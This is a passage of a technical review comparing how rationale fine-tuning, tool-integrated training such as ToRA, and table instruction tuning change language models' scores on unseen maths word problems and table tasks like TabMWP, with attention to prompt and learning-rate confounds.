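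LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B fit the ToRA claim better. Compared with the few-shot scores of their base versions, both improved slightly on GSM8K and lost six to nine points on tabular problems. But LLaMA-3.1-8B improved on both tasks compared with its base version's zero-shot scores, so for that model the contrast between familiar and unseen problems appears only when the base version is given examples in its prompt.

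It is unclear whether the models were trained on GSM8K alone or on GSM8K and SVAMP together, because Wang and Zhang describe the training data both ways. Their results suggest that they trained separate models for each dataset. For all four base models, the final version of their method has the same GSM8K score in the table of in-domain results and in a later table of models trained only on GSM8K, while the SVAMP scores in the two tables differ. The TabMWP scores therefore probably come from models trained on GSM8K alone. This makes little difference to the question about tables, because neither dataset contains them.

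### Rationales without numbers

Wang and Zhang attribute the losses to the way an ordinary rationale mixes a strategy that applies to many problems with calculations that apply to just one. They propose training on the strategy alone, in a format they call a chain of meta-thought.

The teacher model wrote these abstract rationales under instructions to describe the reasoning steps with variable names and not to calculate any numbers. For the bead problem, it might write, "Multiply the weight of each kind of bead by its price per kilogram, then add the costs to get the total." The student model learns to produce such text with the usual SFT loss. At test time, it gets the ordinary instruction to think step by step and has to do the calculations too, which it was not fine-tuned to do.

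The next table gives TabMWP scores for both kinds of rationale, before and after reinforcement learning on the training problems.

| Base model | Base, few-shot | Ordinary rationales | Abstract rationales | Ordinary + RL | Abstract + RL | Abstract + RL with confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.0 | 46.4 | 59.7 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 53.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 73.9 |
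| Qwen3-4B | 70.3 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 63.4 | 71.4 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 69.7 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |

Before any reinforcement learning, abstract rationales beat ordinary ones on all four models, by between 4.6 and 13.3 points. With abstract rationales, each model scores at least as high as its zero-shot base score. Compared with the few-shot base scores, LLaMA-3.1-8B is 4.7 points higher, Qwen3-8B is about level, Qwen3-4B is slightly lower, and Qwen2.5-7B is 8.8 points lower.

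This is good evidence that the content of the training text affects the drop in performance on tables. It is weaker evidence for the explanation in terms of strategy and calculation, because the instruction changed too. The models learned to write abstract rationales when asked for them, but the test used a different instruction, so the training may have disturbed their ordinary way of solving problems less.

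Length is another possible explanation, since the abstract rationales averaged 133 tokens and the ordinary ones 255. Wang and Zhang tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 write numerical rationales as short as the abstract ones. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 78.5% after training on the short rationales, 81.4% with full-length ones and 86.0% with abstract ones. Qwen2.5-7B's scores were in the same order, so shortening the rationales didn't help on GSM8K. The paper has no such comparison for TabMWP, where the losses were larger.

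Reinforcement learning narrows the difference between ordinary and abstract rationales. Among the models trained on ordinary rationales, it raised the scores of LLaMA-3.1-8B by 12.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 9.8, but did little for the two Qwen3 models. When both sets of models are trained with the same kind of reward for correct answers, the advantage of abstract rationales shrinks to less than 1.5 points on three of the models. It remains large only on Qwen3-4B, at 8.0 points.

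The last column adds a second reward, which depends on how certain the model was of its calculations:

$$r_{\text{confidence}} = \begin{cases} +0.1\,e^{-H_{\max}} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -0.3\,e^{-H_{\max}} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy at any number that the model computed instead of copying from the problem. A model with no uncertainty earns 0.1 for a correct answer and loses 0.3 for a wrong one. An even split between two tokens at its least certain number halves both amounts. The aim is to discourage confident early mistakes, which spoil every later step.

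On TabMWP, this reward added about one point for three of the models and 9.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. The larger gain deserves some caution, because when Wang and Zhang repeated the full method with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.3% instead of 73.9%, back below its few-shot base score.

### What a fair comparison needs

Wang and Zhang's results still lack one score, $F_k$, the fine-tuned model's score with the same worked examples as its base model. With that score, an experimenter could compare the two models twice, once without examples and once with them:

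$$F_0 - B_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_k - B_k$$

If both differences were clearly negative, the prompt could no longer explain the loss. If only the second were negative, the model might instead have lost some of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. For the LLaMA-2 models, neither plain SFT nor WizardMath has a published $F_k$ on tables.

The examples should include tables and both types of question. Because scores vary so much with the choice of examples, both models need to be tested with the same several sets. The grader has to accept answers in words. Scoring numerical and multiple-choice questions separately would show whether a loss came from the maths or from the form of the answer, and checking a sample of responses marked wrong would show how often the model had solved the problem. All of this requires only more test runs on existing models, although even a well-matched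 test can mislead if the fine-tuning stopped too early.

The ToRA paper's comparison is also useful for a practical reason. A developer with a base model and a set of table problems can either fine-tune the model on rationales for other problems or put a few worked examples in the prompt. $F_0 - B_k$ is the right measure for that choice, and the results favour the examples. Plain SFT scored lower than prompting with examples at all three sizes of LLaMA-2, though never by much more than could be due to chance. The fine-tuned versions of all four newer models also scored lower.

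Far fewer results support the stronger claim that the training itself damages performance on unseen problems. With matched prompts, Platypus-2 7B and 70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower after training, though the drop for Qwen3-4B was within chance. Platypus-2 13B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B scored higher. The two clearest drops are also weak evidence of harm confined to unseen tasks, because Platypus-2 70B declined just as much on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse on its own training task than it had with a few examples and no training.

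## How does training on programs and tool use change the result?

The models that Gou and colleagues trained to write and run code scored higher on TabMWP than their base models at every size. Prompting is unlikely to explain the gain, because only the base models were given worked examples, which probably put the trained models at a disadvantage. The same difference in prompting could explain the losses from plain SFT.

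The gains are harder to attribute to any one part of the method. ToRA's training solutions were in a different format from those used for plain SFT, were written by a different author and were more numerous. The finished models also had an interpreter during the test.

### How ToRA learns to use an interpreter

ToRA models use the alternating format shown earlier with the bead problem. The first round has a passage in words ($r_1$), a program ($a_1$), and the interpreter's output ($o_1$), and the next round begins with $r_2$. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or has run code three times. The models averaged only 1.02 rounds per problem.

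Existing datasets had solutions in words or in code, but none that alternated between the two, so Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 write new ones. They showed it a few examples of the format and gave it the training problems from GSM8K and MATH. On its first attempt, GPT-4 solved 94.4% of the GSM8K problems and 64.3% of the MATH problems. They then sampled ten more attempts at each problem it had missed, which raised the totals to 98.2% and 83.1%. After they removed solutions with wrong answers or code that failed, about 16,000 remained. Hard problems are somewhat under-represented, since GPT-4 solved 97.7% of the easiest MATH problems but only 68.0% of the hardest.

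They also tried giving GPT-4 the human-written solutions as hints. GPT-4 tended to copy the hint and ignore the interpreter's output, especially when the two differed, so they stopped using hints.

The first stage of training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these solutions. For a problem $q$ and a solution with $n$ passages, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r_i a_i \mid q,\, r_1 a_1 o_1 \ldots r_{i-1} a_{i-1} o_{i-1};\, \theta)$$

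where $a_n$ is empty because the last passage contains the answer and no code. (The formula printed in the paper starts at the second passage, probably through a slip in the indexing.) Each output $o_i$ appears only to the right of the bar, as context and not as a target.

The second stage adds variety, because the GPT-4 data mostly contains one solution per problem. For the sampling described earlier, Gou and colleagues used CodeLLaMA models (LLaMA-2 with further training on code) that had completed the first stage. This produced 233,000 distinct correct solutions, and the 34B model produced another 69,000 by continuing failed attempts from various lines. They took up to four of these extra solutions per problem, added them to the GPT-4 data, and trained the final models on the resulting 69,000 examples, compared with about 15,000 for plain SFT.

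### What happened on tables

The next table compares the LLaMA-2 versions of ToRA with the rationale-trained models from the same paper. All figures are percentages correct on TabMWP.

| Size | Base model | Plain SFT | WizardMath | ToRA | ToRA's change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.1 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 42.4 | +11.3 |
| 13B | 39.5 | 35.8 | 46.7 | 47.2 | +7.7 |
| 70B | 57.5 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 74.0 | +16.5 |

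ToRA's gains are 3.5 to 7.9 standard errors by the unpaired method used earlier, so chance is very unlikely to explain any of them.

ToRA's advantage over rationale-trained models is less consistent. On tables, ToRA-13B beats WizardMath-13B by only half a point, although it leads by 29 points on MATH. At 7B, the lead on tables is 4.3 points, or about two standard errors. The paper's headline example, in which WizardMath falls below its base model and ToRA rises far above it, holds only at 70B.

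The two smaller models, ToRA-7B and ToRA-13B, also improved less on the tabular problems in TabMWP than on other unseen problems. They gained more than 20 points on each of GSM-Hard, SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS.

The versions built on CodeLLaMA, called ToRA-Code, did better on tables, scoring 51.6% at 7B, 65.4% at 13B and 70.5% at 34B. The 13B version beat the LLaMA-2 version of the same size by 18.2 points, although both were trained on the same 69,000 examples. CodeLLaMA's earlier training on code helped more on these problems than ToRA's training helped LLaMA-2 13B.

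### How much comes from the tool, and how much from training?

A model can use an interpreter without any fine-tuning. Two prompting methods from 2022, PAL (program-aided language models) and Program of Thoughts, bring about program-based reasoning by putting a few problems with programs as their solutions in the prompt. Gou and colleagues tested several models with PAL, which allows a rough split of the total gain:

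$$\underbrace{T - B_{\text{words}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(B_{\text{program}} - B_{\text{words}})}_{\text{tool, no training}} + \underbrace{(T - B_{\text{program}})}_{\text{training}}$$

Here $B_{\text{words}}$ and $B_{\text{program}}$ are the base model's scores with the two kinds of prompt, and $T$ is the score after ToRA training.

| Model | Rationale prompt | Program prompt | After ToRA training | Gain from tool | Gain from training |
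|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 95.9 | not trained | +28.8 | – |
| ChatGPT | 69.1 | 79.9 | not trained | +10.8 | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 57.5 | 59.5 | 74.0 | +2.0 | +14.5 |
| CodeLLaMA 7B | not reported | 47.3 | 51.6 | – | +4.3 |
| CodeLLaMA 13B | not reported | 59.5 | 65.4 | – | +5.9 |
| CodeLLaMA 34B | not reported | 63.1 | 70.5 | – | +7.4 |

GPT-4's gain is probably exaggerated, because its rationale score was unusually low in this test set-up. It scored 90.8% with rationales in the other test, and the program prompt's 95.9% is only about five points higher. Some of the apparent benefit of programs may also come from printing answers in a form that is easier to grade. GPT-4 could reach 95.9% only if the grader accepted most of the multiple-choice answers that programs printed, and a name such as "Sandwich City" is easier to recognise on its own than inside a sentence.

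For LLaMA-2 70B, the interpreter alone added two points, which could be due to chance, and training added 14.5, so the interpreter explains little of that model's improvement. Program prompts lowered its score by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on ASDiv, but raised it by 14.0 on GSM-Hard, which uses very large numbers. An interpreter helps most when the arithmetic is the main difficulty, and the arithmetic in TabMWP is seldom as hard as in GSM-Hard.

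The split is incomplete for CodeLLaMA because the paper has no rationale-prompted scores for it. Only the gain from training can be measured, and it is modest on TabMWP. CodeLLaMA's scores there rose by four to seven points after training, compared with 27 to 39 points on GSM8K. The 4.3-point TabMWP gain at 7B is just under two standard errors.

CodeLLaMA without ToRA's training also beat the ToRA-trained LLaMA-2 models on tables. With a program prompt, CodeLLaMA 13B scored 12.3 points higher than ToRA-13B, and CodeLLaMA 7B scored 4.9 points higher than ToRA-7B. At both sizes, ToRA scored higher on all the other tests in the comparison. One possible reason is that training on code, which is full of structured data, helps a model match names to values in a table, though Gou and colleagues did not test this.

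### Format, author and number of examples

Gou and colleagues isolated the effect of format better, but on MATH. They trained LLaMA-2 models on equal amounts of MATH data, each in one of three formats, and left out the second stage of training. Tool-integrated solutions, which alternate between words and programs, beat rationales by 29.0 points and programs without words by 6.7. The order was the same for GPT-4 without fine-tuning, which scored 42.5% with rationales, 51.8% with programs and 61.6% with tool-integrated solutions.

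These results show that code helps on competition problems like those in the training data, but not whether the format protects a model's performance on tables. For TabMWP, the paper reports results only for the full ToRA recipe and plain SFT, which differ in the author and number of solutions as well as the format. ToRA's second stage of training alone added about four points on MATH.

A clean test would train the same base model on two versions of the same solutions, one in words and one with code, and test both models on tabular word problems. None of the studies below did this with TabMWP, but some made similar comparisons on other unseen maths problems.

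### Do programs beat rationales on other unseen problems?

In an early comparison, *MAmmoTH* (Yue, Qu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and CodeLLaMA on 260,000 examples, some solved with rationales and others with programs. In an ablation, training on the rationales alone gave an average of 32% across nine maths tests, while the full mixture gave 47.9%. But the full mixture also had roughly 70,000 more examples, and four of the nine tests came from datasets used in training. The result is therefore good evidence for training on the mixture, but weak evidence that combining the two formats improves transfer to other tasks.

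Yue and colleagues made a claim similar to the ToRA paper's, that training on GSM8K-style rationales hurts performance on other maths tasks. On AQuA, a multiple-choice test of algebra problems, LLaMA-2 70B scored 40.9% and WizardMath-70B scored 20.0%. They tried each model with and without worked examples and kept its better score, so this comparison is fairer than the one on TabMWP. But random guessing among AQuA's five options would also score 20%. Fine-tuning may have made WizardMath less likely to choose an option, and its score is weak evidence of how much algebra it could still do.

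Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning*, kept the source of the problems closer to constant. They had a larger LLaMA model rewrite ordinary solutions so that a placeholder replaced the result of every calculation. For the bead problem, such a chain would include these steps:

```text
5 * 3.42 = y1
4 * 1.95 = y2
3 * 2.18 = y3
y1 + y2 + y3 = y4
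```

An equation solver fills in all the placeholders after the model finishes writing. The model still has to copy the right prices from the table, as it would when writing a program. Wang and Zhang's abstract rationales, by contrast, left out the numbers altogether and used no tool.

Gao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 7B mostly on GSM8K, with 691 one-step problems from ASDiv, and tested it on SVAMP and MAWPS.

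| LLaMA-2 7B | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, eight worked examples | 38.4 | 60.5 |
| Fine-tuned on rationales | 48.2 | 73.0 |
| Fine-tuned on chains with placeholders | 51.7 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary rationales raised the base model's scores by about ten points on SVAMP and twelve on MAWPS, and the placeholders and solver added another 3.5 and 5.9 points. In the ToRA paper, the same base model started from nearly identical scores, but plain SFT on rationales lowered them by 6.1 and 0.9 points. The one-step ASDiv problems in the first experiment's training data may explain some of this reversal, since many MAWPS problems also take one step. The ToRA paper's plain SFT mix had competition solutions from MATH instead.

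In *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most closely matches the content of the two kinds of training data. They started with correct rationales for GSM8K and MATH problems and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with code for the calculations, keeping the original steps. This left about 483,000 pairs of solutions. They then trained pretrained models on either the rationales or the versions with code. The table gives results on four unseen tests.

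| Unseen test | LLaMA-3-8B, rationales | LLaMA-3-8B, tools | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rationales | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 91.6 | 87.8 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| SVAMP | 81.6 | 77.8 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| CollegeMath | 30.2 | 30.5 | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Average | 54.2 | 54.5 | 63.1 | 66.8 |

LLaMA-3-8B's averages are almost equal because tools lowered its score by 3.8 points on each set of simple word problems but raised it by 8.6 on olympiad problems. The in-domain results show the same pattern, with rationales ahead by 3.0 points on GSM8K and tools ahead by 9.7 on MATH. Tools helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B slightly on the simple sets, but most of its gain came from olympiad problems.

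These scores compare two fine-tuned models, so they can't show whether either one fell below its base model. But they suggest that much of ToRA's advantage over plain SFT on easy problems came from something other than the format. Many TabMWP problems need only simple arithmetic, so a matched comparison on tables might show a much smaller gap than the 11 to 21 points between ToRA and plain SFT.

Another 2025 method leaves the model's existing parameters unchanged. In *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Alazraki and Rei (2025) trained a small addition to the instruction-tuned model Llama 3 8B Instruct so that it could call operations such as multiplication. Their system, TECTON, uses the addition to collect possible tool calls at each step, then switches it off and lets the original model choose among them. This kind of training can't erase the model's earlier abilities,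 because they are all still there when the addition is off.

After training on a version of GSM8K with enlarged numbers, the better variant of TECTON scored 14.7 to 18.7 points higher than rationale prompting on enlarged versions of ASDiv, MAWPS and SVAMP. Alazraki and Rei enlarged the numbers because current models could already do much of the original arithmetic. Llama 3 scores 79.6% on ordinary GSM8K, but only 37.3% with rationale prompting on the enlarged version. The gains therefore come from tests where a calculator is especially useful, and the study doesn't compare TECTON with a model fine-tuned on rationales.

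### Does tool use learned on maths help in other subjects?

More recent work trains models through reinforcement learning to use code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with a Python interpreter. Each attempt scored 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, and received a second score from −1 to 1 for the format of its tool calls. They then tested the models on graduate-level science (GPQA), questions that require theorems (TheoremQA), and a mix of subjects (WebInstruct).

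| Size | Test | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, after RL on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GPQA | 32.4 | 28.5 | 35.6 |
| 7B | TheoremQA | 41.4 | 35.2 | 50.3 |
| 7B | WebInstruct | 60.4 | 52.3 | 73.6 |
| 32B | GPQA | 38.6 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| 32B | TheoremQA | 48.2 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
| 32B | WebInstruct | 68.5 | 61.9 | 82.3 |

Giving the tool to models without RL training lowered every score in the table. After RL training, every score was higher than it had been without a tool. The skill seems to carry over from maths, but one weakness of the comparison is that the first two columns of scores come from instruction-tuned models, while the RL runs started from models that had only been pretrained, so the difference isn't purely the effect of RL.

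The other weakness is that no model in the table was trained with the same RL but without a tool. Huan and colleagues found that text-only RL on maths improved a model's performance on graduate-level science, so RL can produce this kind of transfer without an interpreter. Chen and colleagues saw improvement in philosophy as well as physics, which also hints at a more general effect, since philosophy questions rarely need much calculation.

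Consistent formatting seems to matter a great deal in their ablation. Without the two-part reward, the 7B model scored 60.2% on WebInstruct, no better than the instruction-tuned model without a tool. It still scored 23.5% on the 2025 AIME, a hard maths competition, compared with 1.1% for the instruction-tuned model. So a model can become much better at maths with a tool without improving on other subjects.

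In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took two Qwen3 "thinking" models, which already write long rationales, and trained them on maths alone, first to imitate tool-using solutions and then with RL. The 4B model's scores rose from 27.5% to 42.0% on FrontierScience, which requires scientific computation, from 64.4% to 68.8% on GPQA-Diamond, and from 51.4% to 55.6% on LiveCodeBench. The 30B model also improved on all three. The base models were tested without the interpreter, so the gains combine the effects of training and tool access.

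### What happens when the tool is missing?

Cheng and colleagues also measured how tool training affects a model's ability to reason in words, which the ToRA paper did not measure. They used the 4B thinking model and BeyondAIME, a set of competition-level maths problems.

| Training of the 4B model | With tool | Words only | Word-only answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 54.3 | 0% |
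| Imitation of tool-using solutions | 53.5 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Imitation of a mixture with text-only solutions | 53.0 | 49.0 | 19% |

Training the model to imitate tool-using solutions raised its score by 3.2 points with the tool but lowered it by 20.2 points without it. The model had learned to depend on code, so without an interpreter it still wrote programs, made up their outputs, and continued from those numbers until it reached the length limit. Mixing in text-only solutions recovered most of the loss. After the RL stage, the 4B model scored 58.5% using text alone, above its original 54.3%.

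This is a clear case of harm from imitating tool use, on the same kind of problem as the training data. It limits what can be concluded from ToRA's results, because the gains on TabMWP come from a model and an interpreter working together, and Gou and colleagues did not report how well the trained models solve table problems in words alone. A developer who needs a model to work both with and without an interpreter would have to test both.

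The first row also shows that offering the tool before any training lowered the 4B model's score by four points, even though the model called it only 0.07 times per attempt. The 30B model lost eight points and made almost no calls. With so few calls, bad results from the interpreter can hardly explain these losses, so the change in the prompt is the likelier cause. Comparisons between tool and text modes therefore need the same care with prompts as comparisons between base and fine-tuned models.

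### Problems that suit words better

An interpreter runs a program exactly as written, even when the plan behind it is wrong. Gou and colleagues describe a model that was asked for the smallest multiple of 13 greater than 500. Its program added 13 to 500 and printed 513 without an error, but the correct answer is 507. The researchers examined 100 failed solutions to MATH problems by hand and attributed 38% to faulty reasoning and 18% to syntax or runtime errors. Another 3% involved problems that could not be turned into a program and that the model also got wrong in words.

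Yue and colleagues found that programs work poorly for commonsense reasoning, formal logic and abstract algebra, especially when no existing software library covers the problem. A question about whether an argument is valid may involve no calculation, and writing it as code can be harder than answering it. Their models therefore try a program first and switch to a rationale if the code won't run. This helps when the code crashes, but not when it runs and solves the wrong problem.

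Writing code can lower a model's score even on simple arithmetic problems. In the ToRA paper, ChatGPT scored between five and seven points lower with program prompts than with rationales on each of SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS, but almost eleven points higher on TabMWP. Tables were an exception among the easy tests, perhaps because of how the grader handled answers in words.

On harder problems, solutions often use words and code for different purposes. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, a 2025 analysis of tool-trained models, describes solutions in which the model first derives an equation in words from a geometric problem, then uses code to solve the equation. The MATH results are consistent with this pattern. Removing the words from ToRA-70B's solutions cut its precalculus score from 30.4% to 14.7%, but its number theory score only from 54.6% to 48.9%. Many number theory problems can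 be solved by a program that tries all the possibilities.

Xu and colleagues tried to teach each model when to use each format. For every training problem, they put its rationale or its tool-integrated solution in the prompt as an example and measured which one helped the base model more on 100 other problems. They used the results to choose which solutions to include in the fine-tuning data. LLaMA-3-8B then averaged 57.6% on the four unseen tests, about three points higher than when trained on either format alone. It ran code 0.12 times per problem on GSM8K and 2.33 times on MATH. Training on both versions of every solution gave only 54.4%, so the benefit came from matching the format to the problem and the model.

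## Do models trained on tables carry the skill to other tables and tasks?

Researchers have also fine-tuned models on tables and then tested them on unfamiliar tables and on tasks without tables. Many table datasets contain answers without rationales, so these studies can help separate the effect of imitating rationales from the effect of fine-tuning on a narrow task.

Recent work on table models uses TabMWP as one test among many. *What Really Matters for Table LLMs?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports TabMWP scores for three instruction-tuned base models with about 7 billion parameters and for 12 versions fine-tuned on tables from outside TabMWP. The best of those 12 scored 83.0%. The best score in Wang and Zhang's experiments, also without training on TabMWP, was 74.3%. TAMA, which was trained on 200 TabMWP problems, scored 65.1%. All of these scores are below the 90.2% that people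 scored and the 95.9% that GPT-4 reached with program prompts in 2023. But the lower scores come from small models, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do.

### Published table models and their base models

Deng and Mihalcea (2025) introduced TAMA in *Rethinking Table Instruction Tuning*. Before building it, they compared three table models published by other teams with the base models those teams had started from. They used the same prompts and grading for both, so the comparison is fairer than most of those in the ToRA paper.

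Table-Syn contains artificial table tasks, such as finding the row with a missing cell, and none of the three models had trained on it. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and AI2ARC has school science questions. Each cell gives the score before and after table training.

| Table model | Base model | Table-Syn | IFEval | MMLU | AI2ARC |
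|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableLlama | LongLoRA 7B (pretrained) | 2.4 → 0.0 | 31.4 → 25.8 | 44.2 → 30.3 | 42.2 → 30.9 |
| TableLLM | CodeLLaMA 13B Instruct | 33.4 → 18.4 | 48.3 → 30.5 | 44.7 → 35.9 | 48.7 → 34.8 |
| TableBenchLLM | LLaMA 3.1 8B (pretrained) | 13.4 → 9.0 | 32.1 → 32.9 | 62.1 → 52.7 | 74.4 → 53.5 |

Eleven of the 12 scores fell. The Table-Syn results are the least informative, because the test used only 500 problems and two of the base models could solve few of them. TableLlama fell from 12 correct answers to none on that test. TableLLM's 15-point drop is about 5.5 standard errors by the unpaired method, which is too large to be due to chance.

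Part of the Table-Syn loss probably comes from the models' failure to follow formatting instructions. The tasks require answers in JSON, a standard layout for structured data, and the table models often didn't use it. When asked for five famous mothers in JSON, TableLlama replied with a list that repeated "Mommy", "Dad" and "Baby", and TableLLM wrote a program to load a data file that didn't exist. Formatting didn't cause the drops on MMLU and AI2ARC, because Deng and Mihalcea scored those tests by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the option letters, rather than by grading its written answer.

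### Harm without rationales

Deng and Mihalcea blame the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. All three published models were trained at 0.00002. To test this, they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B at several learning rates, each time on 500 examples from one table dataset. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 66.0 on MMLU and 79.6 on IFEval.

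| Training data | Target text | MMLU, rate 0.000001 | MMLU, rate 0.00001 | IFEval, rate 0.000001 | IFEval, rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | a one-word verdict on a claim | 66.7 | 30.0 | 77.7 | 25.7 |
| FeTaQA | a sentence | 65.8 | 63.7 | 77.8 | 31.4 |
| HiTab | a short answer | 66.4 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 29.7 |

At the lower learning rate, the model kept nearly all of its general performance. At ten times that rate, its IFEval score fell by about 50 points whichever dataset it was trained on, and training on TabFact lowered its MMLU score to close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

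None of these targets is a rationale. A TabFact target is just "entailed" or "refuted", yet training on 500 of them did more damage than any rationale training in the ToRA paper. So a loss on unseen tasks after rationale fine-tuning does not by itself show that the rationales caused it, since ordinary fine-tuning with too large a learning rate can also cause such a loss.

Deng and Mihalcea suspect that TabFact did the most harm because general instruction tuning includes fewer fact-checking tasks than question-answering tasks, so models have to change more to learn fact-checking. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to answer any prompt with one of two words. MMLU scores would then fall sharply because the option letters had become unlikely outputs, even if the model's knowledge was intact.

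### TAMA

To build TAMA, Deng and Mihalcea fine-tuned the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B at the lower learning rate on 2,600 examples, 200 from each of 13 table datasets. The examples they print have short answers or single sentences as targets rather than worked solutions.

TAMA scored 64.9% on Table-Syn, up from its base model's 53.6%, a gain of 3.7 standard errors. (The 13.4% in the earlier table is for the version of the base model without instruction tuning.) Scores on MMLU, AI2ARC and a graduate-level science test barely changed, and IFEval fell from 79.6 to 74.7. Training on bare answers about tables can therefore improve performance on unseen table tasks with only a small loss elsewhere.

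The gain is fragile, though. After a third pass through the training data, the Table-Syn score fell to 52.6%, just below the base model's. The method also did not reliably help on MMTU, a much broader collection of table tasks that Deng and Mihalcea added later.

| Base model | Base score on MMTU | After TAMA's training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.3 | 21.1 and 16.9 (two versions) |
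| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.9 | 33.9 |

They emphasise the last result, the highest they found for a model of this size. But it is only one point above the untrained model, and both LLaMA versions lost more than four points. Another team trained Table-R1-Zero on tables with reinforcement learning. It scored 26.6, also about one point above LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct. A ranking of only table models would not show how little most of them improve on their base models.

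TAMA's score on TabMWP rose from 40.0% to 65.1%, but this is an in-domain gain because TabMWP was one of its 13 training sets. Deng and Mihalcea list GPT-4 at 67.1%, which would put TAMA, an 8B model, almost level with it. That figure matches the ToRA paper's unusually low score for GPT-4 with rationales, so the small gap may come from the older test set-up.

### Twelve models and an unseen TabMWP

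The published table models differ in both base model and training data, so it is hard to tell which explains a result. Deng, Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by fine-tuning three instruction-tuned models (Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi 3 Small) on each of four training sets. From TableLlama's training set, they kept only the parts drawn from FeTaQA, HiTab and TabFact. All 12 runs used a learning rate of 0.0000005, half the rate used for TAMA.

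The next table gives accuracy on TabMWP, with the change from the base model in brackets.

| Training data | Examples | Average target, in words | Mistral | OLMo | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.9 | 54.4 | 76.1 |
| TableLlama | 107,000 | 2 | 71.2 (+4.3) | 72.9 (+18.5) | 74.8 (−1.3) |
| TableGPT | 66,000 | 23 | 62.2 (−4.7) | 65.6 (+11.2) | 76.8 (+0.7) |
| TableLLM | 80,500 | 50 | 75.0 (+8.1) | 65.5 (+11.1) | 81.2 (+5.1) |
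| TableBench | 20,000 | 190 | 70.6 (+3.7) | 62.6 (+8.2) | 83.0 (+6.9) |

Ten of the 12 models improved on TabMWP without training on it. The grading was more forgiving than in earlier tests. A second language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, extracted the answer from each response, so a model would not have lost points for putting its answer in an unusual place.

Training on reasoning rather than short answers made no consistent difference to TabMWP scores. Training on TableLlama's targets, which are mostly one or two words long, raised scores by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 8.1 for TableLLM and 6.3 for TableBench. OLMo gained most from the shortest targets and Phi from the longest.

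Length also doesn't reliably show how much a target resembles a rationale. TableBench has the longest targets on average, but many are single words. In the TableLLM example that Deng and colleagues print, the answer ("a total of 11 works") comes before the explanation that one can count the entries in a column. A model that imitates this order writes the answer first, so the explanation can't help it find the answer.

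### Familiar task, unfamiliar tables

Results on other table tests are less favourable. TabFact and InfoTabs both ask whether a table supports a claim, but their tables come from different parts of Wikipedia. Training Mistral on the TableLlama data, which includes TabFact, raised its TabFact score from 62.3% to 86.8% and lowered its InfoTabs score from 42.8% to 27.7%. OLMo and Phi also improved on TabFact and got worse on InfoTabs.

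Training on the TableGPT data, which has no fact-checking examples, raised OLMo's and Phi's scores on both tests. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, an earlier version of the study, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest that models trained on TabFact learn which patterns go with each label, while tasks such as error detection teach models to reason about a table. That would explain the gains for OLMo and Phi, but not why the same data lowered Mistral's InfoTabs score by seven points.

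Some of the losses on these two tests come from the grader. It accepted a response only if it contained the correct label and not the wrong one, so a response that explained why a claim was "entailed" and not "refuted" would fail. After training on TableLLM's explained answers, Mistral scored 11.9% on TabFact. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so this score can't measure how well Mistral reads tables.

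Deng and colleagues also examined 1,000 responses from the Phi model trained on TableLLM data and sorted its reasoning errors into types. About 67% were lookup errors (failures to find or use the right part of the table), 14% were calculation errors, and 12% were failures to follow the instructions. There is no such breakdown for the untrained Phi, so it isn't clear whether training made lookup errors more or less common.

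### Why Mistral lost its instruction following

The same 12 models had very different results on IFEval.

| Training data | Mistral | OLMo | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 45.6 | 60.7 |
| TableLlama | 38.0 | 46.8 | 70.1 |
| TableGPT | 31.4 | 48.9 | 70.0 |
| TableLLM | 29.6 | 42.8 | 64.8 |
| TableBench | 31.8 | 45.2 | 63.3 |

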